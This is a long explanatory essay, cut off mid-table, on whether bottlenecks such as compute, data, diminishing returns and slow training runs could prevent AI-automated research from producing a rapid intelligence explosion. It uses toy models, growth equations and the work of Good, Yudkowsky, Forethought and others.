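# Bottlenecks to a Rapid Intelligence Explosion and How to Assess Them

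## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is a bottleneck?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence that happens because AI systems take over the research that improves AI. The idea dates from the 1960s and was for decades a thought experiment. It has become a practical question, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the event by its pace: advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. (R&D is research and development; the colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.)

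Some authors define "intelligence explosion" more strictly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term only when capabilities go to infinity in finite time, as they do in certain equations. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects this of a real system; something would make the equations stop applying first. Even without infinite growth, making years of progress in months would be drastic.

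A bottleneck is a scarce input or slow step that limits a whole process, so that adding more of everything else helps little. If AI systems could write a year's worth of research code overnight, but testing it on the available chips still took a year, the chips would be the bottleneck.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

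The argument for an intelligence explosion needs a further premise, because a machine that can improve on its own design may not improve it by much. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this premise the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, a 10 percent gain in one generation might yield a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would still be more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain would level off at about 21 percent, however many generations followed.

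Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing had an almost empty field to work in, so it is weaker evidence about designers who arrive after the easy discoveries.

Good's argument also leaves out time. If each machine is 10 percent better than the last and each takes a year to build, the result is steady compound growth. For the growth rate to rise, the rounds must get shorter or the percentage gains must get bigger, and one does not guarantee the other. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even if each improvement takes more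 work than the last, because more workers, better tools and shared results can outpace the growing workload. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on whether the capacity to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the research, which complete automation of AI research does not by itself determine.

### How AI progress happens today

AI developers can build a better system by using more computing power ("compute") and data, or by improving the software. Software here means everything apart from the hardware, including the model's structure, the learning algorithm, the selection of training data, and the tools around the finished model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives GPT-3 as the standard example of improvement through more compute and data. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working programs,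 while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

In practice the two go together. A researcher at an AI company has an idea, such as a change to the learning algorithm, writes the code and tests it in experiments, often on small models. Ideas that work go into a large training run, in which the model learns from data. This can occupy a great many chips for three months or more. The company then runs the finished model for its customers and, increasingly, for its own researchers. It therefore needs experimental compute to test ideas, training compute to produce the final model, and inference compute to run it.

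Research takes up more of AI development than outsiders tend to assume. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that never directly reached a public product. In another estimate, researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

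All of these inputs have been growing fast. Staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability, has grown alongside them. Most estimates in Cunningham and colleagues' review have it improving by a factor of three to ten each year. Because everything grew together, there is no clean historical test of what happens when one input stops growing, and much of the dispute over bottlenecks comes from this gap in the evidence.

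### Three feedback loops

If AI systems do the work of AI researchers, the output of AI development becomes one of its inputs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the resulting better AI improves them further. This loop can run without any additional chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and operate the factories, which increases the number of chips.

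The software loop looks fastest because its product is information. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, so the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. Chips with a new design have to be manufactured and then accumulate in data centres, which takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Software research is also likely to be the first of the three to be fully automated. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to automate it and can generate the necessary training data from their own workflows. Chip engineers, by contrast, work at firms that don't build AI and pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship.

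Forethought estimates that the fastest loop, software, is also the least likely to sustain acceleration on its own. It puts the chance at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These numbers are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The chance is higher for production because twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, as long as raw materials last, while research may yield fewer new ideas per researcher as more researchers are added. If software progress stops accelerating, a slower explosion through hardware is still possible.

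### What a constraint can do

It takes much more to show that something will prevent an intelligence explosion than to show that it will slow AI research down, but people often infer the first from the second. A toy model from Forethought illustrates the difference.

Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers. Each time the researchers double the efficiency of the software they run on, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The first doubling takes two months. The second requires 50 percent more work, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes a month and a half, or 75 percent as long. If every later doubling also takes 75 percent as long as the one before, progress accelerates. The table shows how many months each doubling takes in this case and when four kinds of constraint are added.

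| Constraint | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Does acceleration continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| One-off delay of three months | 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Constant slowdown: every step takes three times as long | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Tightening constraint: its drag doubles at each step | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | No |
| Absolute ceiling after the third doubling | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | never | never | No |

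A one-off delay moves the whole sequence later without changing the length of its steps. A constant slowdown makes every step longer, but each is still shorter than the last. Only the tightening constraint and the ceiling end the acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on this distinction, and its full title adds that data shortages will slow the explosion down.

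A tightening bottleneck stops progress from accelerating only if it tightens fast enough. In this example, the drag must grow by at least a third at each step to cancel the gain from extra researchers. If it grew by 20 percent, each doubling would take 90 percent as long as the last, so progress would still accelerate, but more slowly.

A constant slowdown can still prevent an explosion from being *rapid*. If every step took a hundred times longer, the first doubling alone would take almost 17 years. A claim that a constraint is "merely" a slowdown therefore needs an estimate of how large the slowdown is.

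Some constraints become bottlenecks only as progress speeds up. A training run that takes at least a month hardly matters while each doubling takes two months. Once research could deliver a doubling in two weeks, the training run limits progress, and the time per doubling stops shrinking unless each run also brings a larger gain.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same division mathematically, with a reproduction number much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

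R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and when R is below 1, its effect dies away. The formula does not include the overall speed of research, so more money or staff can make progress faster without changing whether improvements grow from one round to the next. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of an explosion, and a process whose R has just passed 1 can look quite ordinary. Rising difficulty lowers R, which falls to zero near a finite limit.

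Gains made while progress was accelerating also remain after the acceleration ends. In one of Burtsev's illustrative simulations, R rises a little above 1 for a while and then drops back, but AI still reaches broad competence after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. Even a process that slows from the start can produce large gains. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 percent longer than the one before, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

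### Cooks and ovens

Whether a constraint tightens depends on how the inputs to research combine. Economists describe this with a few terms, illustrated here with a bakery.

Suppose a bakery has a hundred cooks and a hundred ovens, and each cook can keep one oven busy. If it hires ten more cooks, it makes hardly any more bread. If it also adds ten ovens, output rises by 10 percent. Cooks and ovens are complements because each is of little use without the other. Gas ovens and electric ovens are substitutes because more of one makes up for less of the other. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For example, a spare cook can save a few minutes per batch by preparing dough in advance, so each extra cook still helps, but less than the one before.

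Elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. While ovens stand idle, 1 percent more cooks means 1 percent more bread, so the elasticity of bread with respect to cooks is 1. When every oven is full, it falls close to 0. This happens because the ratio of cooks to ovens has changed, even though the recipe and the cooks' skill are the same. An elasticity measured when cooks were scarce may therefore be a poor guide to a kitchen crowded with them.

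The worry about the software loop is that it multiplies automated researchers without adding chips for their experiments. If researchers and chips are strong complements, each further gain in AI ability adds less to the pace of research, and the constraint tightens. The constraint may not tighten if clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up even though outside inputs such as human labour and hardware do not grow. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop and add up the loops. Suppose 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability raises the output of new algorithmic improvements by 0.5 percent. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If existing algorithms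 also help people find new ones directly, with a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.7.

Acceleration requires a total above 1. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate; below 1, as in this invented case, the growth rate falls. Because the links in a loop multiply, one link near zero brings the whole loop near zero, however strong the others are. Forecasters often summarize the balance after full automation as a single number, *r*, the returns to research effort, which also has 1 as the dividing line. In a tentative calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the real loops were still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but were getting stronger.

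### How far, and how soon for everyone else?

AI progress could accelerate without going very far, so how far it will go is a separate question. Some components have little room left to improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other parts of AI software have improved by factors of thousands and may do so again. Forethought guesses that software as a whole could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient (twelve successive tenfold gains) before it meets physical limits, with about six more from chip technology and five from chip production on Earth. These estimates are very uncertain. More room for improvement could also let progress reach a higher speed, because it would have longer to accelerate. Ord compares the likely path to an S-curve, which can rise steeply through many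 orders of magnitude before it flattens.

An intelligence explosion might not accelerate the wider economy. *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks the idea of a singularity into a quantity, a claim that the quantity grows at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth brings a discontinuity in human history. The last claim needs its own support, because an AI might become extraordinarily good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result quickly, but much less good at work where feedback is slow or hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of capability narrow and the second broad, and show that narrow capability can accelerate while broad capability and economic output do not.

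Chan and colleagues point out that even broadly superhuman systems would have to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval, so technology as a whole could lag well behind AI. This lag would also affect AI development, because revenue from useful AI already pays for more chips and data. If customers gain little from each new model, developers will find it harder to fund the next data centre.

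## Why examine constraints one by one rather than track a single measure of intelligence?

Forecasters often study an intelligence explosion by tracking one quantity, such as a benchmark score or the overall quality of AI software, and asking whether its growth will speed up. This is convenient because they can compare systems from different years and extrapolate a trend. Examining each input to AI research separately, to see whether it could slow the rest, takes more work and gives a less tidy answer. The reason to do it anyway is that AI's abilities grow unevenly, and some inputs to research are not abilities at all.

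### What an average hides

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against picturing intelligence as a line along which machines move from below human level to above it. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

An average score doesn't show which skill limits a system's research. Suppose two AI systems take one test of writing code and another of choosing experiments. The first system scores 90 and 10, and the second scores 50 on both, so each averages 50. If research needs both skills and the weaker one limits how fast it goes, the second system is a much better researcher. Raising the first system's coding score to 100 would raise its average to 55, but it would do no more research than before.

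Mathematical models have the same problem. They usually represent the quality of AI software with a single variable. Chan and colleagues point out that this variable should cover both efficiency, meaning the same work with less compute, and capability, meaning work that earlier systems could not do. It is unclear how to weigh the two against each other. The weighting matters because efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, while capability gains improve their quality. If no number of mediocre researchers can do the work of one outstanding researcher, counting researchers will understate the value of capability gains.

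According to Ord, many recent models get around the difficulty by measuring only computational efficiency. The amount of AI labour is then the available compute multiplied by that efficiency, so AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that a model of growing intelligence is still missing. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That is reasonable for this one omission, but a model that also leaves out a shortage of compute for experiments may still be too optimistic overall.

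Even a good general index can rise steadily whether research is speeding up or stuck, because an extra point doesn't always add the same amount to research output. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. To find out whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, they need to know how much an extra point adds to research productivity, and they found almost no direct evidence on this. The amount also changes over time, and they judge that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

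### Inputs that thinking cannot supply

"Intelligence" can mean an individual's mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, or it can mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The two differ because most goals also require tools, materials and other people's work, so even a brilliant engineer cannot make a computer chip alone on an island.

People who have the first meaning in mind tend to see individual mental ability as by far the main limit on technological progress, so they expect growth to take off once machines exceed human ability. Under the second meaning, mental ability looks more like one part of a large network that also includes instruments, factories, mines and power stations. Better thinking then speeds up the network only until another part limits it. Computers have been vastly better than people at arithmetic for decades, which has helped science and industry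 a great deal without causing explosive economic growth.

Vinding takes the second view in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argues that even with a million times as many agents working on software, hardware production and energy would soon become bottlenecks, and further progress would require advancing the entire economy. On his view, asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He grants that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but recent trends, especially in hardware, make him sceptical.

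This argument seems stronger for technology in general than for AI software. A new algorithm needs no new mine or factory as long as existing chips are enough to find and test it, and software might improve enormously before more chips are needed. So a lot depends on how "soon" the other bottlenecks arrive, and estimating that requires facts about chips and experiments.

Relieving one bottleneck also exposes the next. A bakery that buys enough ovens may then be limited by flour deliveries, and its records of oven use won't have predicted when. For the same reason, how quickly AI becomes superhuman at AI research is weak evidence of how quickly later work will go when that work depends on measurements nobody has made yet.

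If experiments take up a quarter of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can make the project at most four times faster. But better thinking might also halve the number of experiments needed, which would raise the maximum to eight times. The share of experiments that better thinking can eliminate probably differs a lot between training a language model and testing a drug.

### Yudkowsky's search for the parts of the curve

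The most explicit early statement of the case-by-case view is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky, who thought an intelligence explosion quite possible, asked how much extra thinking power an AI would gain by using its existing thinking power to improve itself.

Yudkowsky usually defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to reach narrow targets among many possible outcomes, in many fields, using little computation. Deep Blue could steer a chess game towards victory but could do nothing else. Natural selection works in many domains but is extremely slow. But Yudkowsky warned that this definition might be a poor tool for studying an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't correspond very directly to anything in the historical record. He suggested reasoning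 about forms of growth closer to what people can observe.

The observations Yudkowsky collected conflicted. Exponentially more computing power let a chess program look only linearly further ahead. Better software helped much more. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. The number of scientific papers had grown exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

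He concluded that no "single grand law" covers all these cases. The return on additional thinking depends on whether the brains become larger, faster, more numerous or better designed, and on what they are working on. Each record covers a different combination of these factors, so using one historical curve as the model for AI would ignore most of this information.

Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows how much the parts of a process can matter. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to produce an average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, understood the difference and could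 increase the reaction in careful steps. Someone with only the graph of overall neutron intensity could not have known how close the reaction was to the much faster regime.

Examining constraints one by one is a step toward a formal mathematical model. Yudkowsky wanted each side of the debate to write down how it thought returns behaved for each kind of investment, say which historical facts would prove that view wrong, and then calculate the consequences.

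### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single measure of intelligence could mislead by combining narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, with broad capability, which makes it useful in the wider economy. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into the search for algorithms, so the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate doesn't include broad capability.

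For broad capability to accelerate too, a longer sum has to exceed 1:

direct effect of existing algorithms + loop through narrow capability + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency. The last term is the percentage change in pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 percent. It is negative if algorithmic gains help less and less with broader tasks.

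In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.3 and the narrow loop is 0.9, so they add up to 1.2 and algorithmic progress accelerates. If the last term is −0.5, the sum for broad capability is 0.7. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then raises the growth rate of the algorithms by about 15 percent and lowers the growth rate of broad capability by about 19 percent. Researchers inside the company would see algorithms improve at an accelerating rate while its customers saw growth in broad capability slow down.

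This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, but a lack of data keeps it behind at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. The fast-moving group would plausibly include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Narrow progress might also help with almost everything else, if a system built to do well on benchmarks discovered a way to learn from very few examples or to keep learning while in use.

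Existing data don't show which of these will happen. Cunningham and colleagues guess that pass-through is roughly constant when all capability is treated as one quantity, because index scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But a general index can't show whether broad capabilities are falling behind narrow ones, so researchers would have to measure the two separately to find out.

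Low scores outside AI research are also weaker evidence against an explosion than they may seem, because a weakness holds up an explosion only if the research needs the missing ability. Yudkowsky observed that the argument doesn't require a machine anywhere near as capable as the one Good described. An AI that is excellent at computer science but poor at charismatic manipulation could still build a better successor.

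The same unevenness exists within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of resources, and AI knows how to improve only one of them. Halving what that process uses reduces the total from 100 to 75. Further halvings bring the total to 62.5, 56.25 and about 53, but never below 50. Each halving doubles the efficiency of that process, but the gain in overall efficiency shrinks from 33 percent to 20, then 11, then 6. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, for example in running finished models more efficiently, and less in designing new model architectures. A count of AI-made improvements is therefore much less informative than a record of where they occurred.

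### Six questions to ask of any constraint

Looking at constraints separately is only useful if the same questions apply to each. The table applies six such questions to a hypothetical company that requires a person to approve every large experiment its AI researchers propose.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input necessary? | Research can continue without an input that is merely useful. | Not technically. The company could drop the rule, unless the law requires it. |
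| What can replace it? | A close substitute turns a bottleneck into an extra cost. | People could check a random sample, or AI could do some of the checking. |
| How fast can supply grow? | The shortage lasts until supply catches up. | Training a new reviewer takes months. |
| Does the constraint tighten with progress? | A constant drag slows an explosion, while a growing one may end it. | Yes, if better AI proposes more experiments. |
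| Can AI loosen it? | Progress may bring its own remedy. | AI could prepare summaries, or propose fewer and better experiments. |
| What observation would show that it binds? | Otherwise nobody can discover that the claim is wrong. | Chips stand idle while proposals wait, and an extra reviewer speeds up research. |

How much a constraint slows progress can change quickly. Suppose staff must review every proposal an AI makes. If they can review 200 a week and the AI makes 100, the rule causes almost no delay. But if the number of proposals doubles every three months, the reviewers are fully occupied after three months, and after a year they can review only one proposal in eight. A study in the first month would have correctly found no bottleneck at that time.

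Whether an input is necessary can depend on engineering or on people's choices, and these call for different evidence. For example, technical information alone can't settle whether a company under competitive pressure will keep a costly safety rule.

Bottlenecks are easy to misidentify. A long queue of proposals doesn't prove that reviewers are the bottleneck, because most of the proposals might be worthless. A high price for an input shows that people want more of it, but they may still have a workable substitute. The best test is to add a little of one input while holding the others fixed. If adding reviewers speeds up research and adding AI researchers does not, review is the bottleneck. Companies rarely run such controlled tests, so the evidence usually comes from idle equipment, waiting times and natural experiments, such as a sudden shortage.

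### The method at work

Chan and colleagues apply roughly this approach to a software intelligence explosion. They assess five possible constraints separately and reach noticeably different judgements.

| Constraint | Their judgement | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Would not prevent an explosion, on limited evidence | Whether estimates from past research hold for a huge AI workforce |
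| Compute | Mixed evidence | Whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs |
| Data | Could be a bottleneck in some domains | How widely AI can learn from quick, checkable feedback |
| Tasks that resist automation | Need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough | Which tasks will remain hard, and how much they matter |
| Slow processes such as training runs | No direct evidence on how far they limit progress | How much the known workarounds can achieve |

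They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. They accept the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. This is a fairly modest claim, since it means that no known constraint clearly blocks this pathway, and they don't estimate how likely AI is to follow it.

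Judging each constraint separately has a practical benefit that a single capability score lacks, since each gap suggests something to measure. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far compute, data, human tasks and slow processes hold up their research. They also want to know how companies divide R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

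But the five judgements in the table are not fully independent, because uncertainty about compute also makes the favourable judgement on diminishing returns less certain. That judgement is based on years when compute was growing fast. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute, in which case returns would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Their calculation of how fast progress could accelerate also assumes that no other bottleneck emerges.

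### Constraints interact

*Against the singularity hypothesis* cites bottlenecks as one reason to think that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on undersupported assumptions about growth. AI progress depends on many components, so slow progress in any one of them could slow the whole. The natural objection is that the components are not independent. If data run short, researchers can look for algorithms that learn from less data, or use compute to generate more. If algorithms stop improving, companies can build larger models. Anyone who considers each input running out while everything else stays the same will therefore overestimate the slowdown.

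This is a good objection to a careless list, but interactions between constraints can also make them harder to overcome. For example, generating data uses chips that could have run experiments or AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, easing one shortage worsens another, and there may not be enough chips for two remedies that would each work alone.

Several small constraints can also combine to stop acceleration. In Forethought's example, each doubling of software efficiency takes 75 percent as long as the one before. If a constraint adds a drag that grows by 12 percent at each step, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last, so progress still accelerates. With three such constraints, if their effects multiply, the figure rises to about 105 percent and progress slows. An analyst who examined each constraint only on its own would correctly find that none could stop the acceleration,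 but would miss that the three together could.

Examining each constraint separately can also mislead, because feedback loops that are too weak on their own can sustain acceleration together. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model so that better AI earns revenue, which buys data and compute. Suppose the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.6, the loop through training compute and data 0.25, and the loop through compute for research another 0.25. None reaches 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but together they add up to 1.1. The resulting explosion would no longer be purely a software one, and it would probably be slower.

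So the interaction objection identifies a limit of the case-by-case method. The six questions can establish what each constraint is like, but someone still has to combine the answers to work out which constraints draw on the same resource, which remedies conflict, and which shortages would arrive at the same time. With more than a few constraints, this becomes very hard to do without a formal model, which is a large part of the forecasters' case for building one.

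### A long list can mislead

Ten reasons why something won't happen are more persuasive than two, even if all ten are weak. Suppose each of ten constraints has a 10 percent chance of preventing an explosion. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one prevents it is about 65 percent. If all ten depend on the same underlying fact, the probability is still 10 percent. Chips, electricity, data centres and investment are largely reasons why compute might be scarce, so they are not fully independent constraints.

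If research needs every input, one real bottleneck is enough to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, so each independent item added to a list of possible bottlenecks raises the probability that one exists. Each item's estimate should be the probability that it would prevent a rapid explosion, because ten constraints that each cause a month's delay add up to ten months at most. Lists of workarounds deserve the same suspicion, since a better way of producing training data doesn't shorten a training run.

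A list of constraints also includes only the remedies its author could think of. Yudkowsky noted that a rational agent will look for ways around obstacles, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out of a reactor. Such an agent would exploit unexpectedly good options and ignore unexpectedly bad ones, so on balance unknown possibilities should raise estimates of what it can do. But he did not want his case to depend on this argument, because an appeal to unknown solutions is nearly impossible to defeat, which makes it insensitive to reality.

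The point seems to deserve more weight for some constraints than for others. There could be many undiscovered ways to learn more from a small experiment, but probably fewer to build a chip factory in a week.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Researchers at MIRI accept the points above about the complexity of intelligence but still expect machines to leave people far behind. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that gains in it may not translate directly into power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks, but they deny that this is any reason to expect AI to stall near the human level. They argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that people reached the moon despite the many limitations of human intelligence.

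This comparison is a sound reply to the argument that superintelligence is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions. A system can be better in every dimension that matters for some purpose, or so much better in a few that its weaknesses make little difference. The comparison is less helpful as an argument about speed, because humans had the brains needed to build a rocket for a very long time before anyone built one.

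In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky also observed that human brains stayed essentially constant while producing all the technological progress in recorded history. He took this as a reason to expect AI to progress faster, because an AI could use its inventions to enlarge or speed up its own brain, which people could never do. On the network view, the same fact shows that mainly a lack of tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge, rather than of brainpower, held progress back. Both readings fit the history, but they differ on how much of what AI research still needs could be worked out by a better mind using the chips and data already available, and how much that mind would have to build, measure or wait for.

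## Do diminishing returns stop AI from speeding up its own progress?

Research usually gets harder as a field matures, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. In AI software, this stops progress from accelerating only if the work needed for each improvement grows faster than the AI workforce. Most estimates from past research slightly favor acceleration, but they are very uncertain.

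### Ideas got harder to find, but chips kept improving

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with its results in several industries. By their count, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues note that agriculture and drug development have also needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

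Even so, improvement doesn't have to slow down. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with about five doublings of transistors per chip. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures for computing power, whose cost halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be somewhat too high.

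Ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find as well. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach this conclusion in an economic analysis summarised by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, and they think it makes an intelligence explosion less likely. It does, but the chip example shows that we can conclude little from this without knowing how much harder ideas become to find with each improvement.

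### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with this equation:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the quality of the technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Each exponent represents a different kind of diminishing returns.

λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.

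β (beta) describes how the difficulty changes as the technology improves. If β is 0, the same number of researchers can keep *A* growing at the same percentage rate forever. If it is 0.4, the growth rate those researchers can achieve falls by about 24 percent each time *A* doubles.

Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose people do the research and the growth rate stays constant. Each time *A* doubles, the last factor shrinks by a factor of 2^β, so *L* has to double β/λ times to compensate. Each doubling of research labour therefore produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio, λ/β, is *r*, the returns to research effort. (The usual definition uses cumulative effort, which doubles in step with labour when labour grows steadily.) The ratio resembles Burtsev's reproduction number, which also divides the help that research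 gets from better AI by the growth in difficulty.

Economists have good reason to like this equation because, as Forethought points out, it can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. But that evidence comes from whole economies growing by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

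### When AI does the research

Human research labour grows slowly. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

The simplest way to represent full automation is to make research labour proportional to efficiency:

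L = C · A

*C* is the fixed stock of compute that runs the AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, which is the same as *r* being above 1, the exponent of *A* is positive, so every improvement raises the percentage growth rate of efficiency. If λ and β are equal, that rate stays constant, and if β is larger, it falls. More compute or a larger δ would speed up growth in all three cases, but wouldn't change which case applies.

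Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table compares λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6. In both cases, the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 87% | 115% |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
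| 5th doubling | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Even with *r* well below 1, this takes only about a decade.

Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency reaches infinity in finite time whenever *r* stays above 1. In the accelerating case in the table, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. Ord shows that such growth is harder to achieve than one would expect from recent economic models, because it also requires the time per round of improvement to approach zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

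The condition for acceleration is also a special case of the condition in the model by Cunningham and colleagues that the strengths of the feedback loops sum to more than 1. In the growth equation, the loop in which existing algorithms help researchers find new ones has strength 1−β, and the loop through AI researchers has strength λ. Their sum, 1+λ−β, is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

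Ord uses the letter *r* for this total, which can cause confusion because *r* here always means the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort. In the accelerating example, Ord's *r* is 1.2, while λ/β is 1.5. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but away from the threshold they are equal only if β is 1, so it would be a mistake to compare an estimate of one with an estimate of the other.

### How large is r?

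Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work, because it only relates effort to results. If efficiency in some field doubled three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, *r* was about 1.5. Forethought collects central estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI made for five kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
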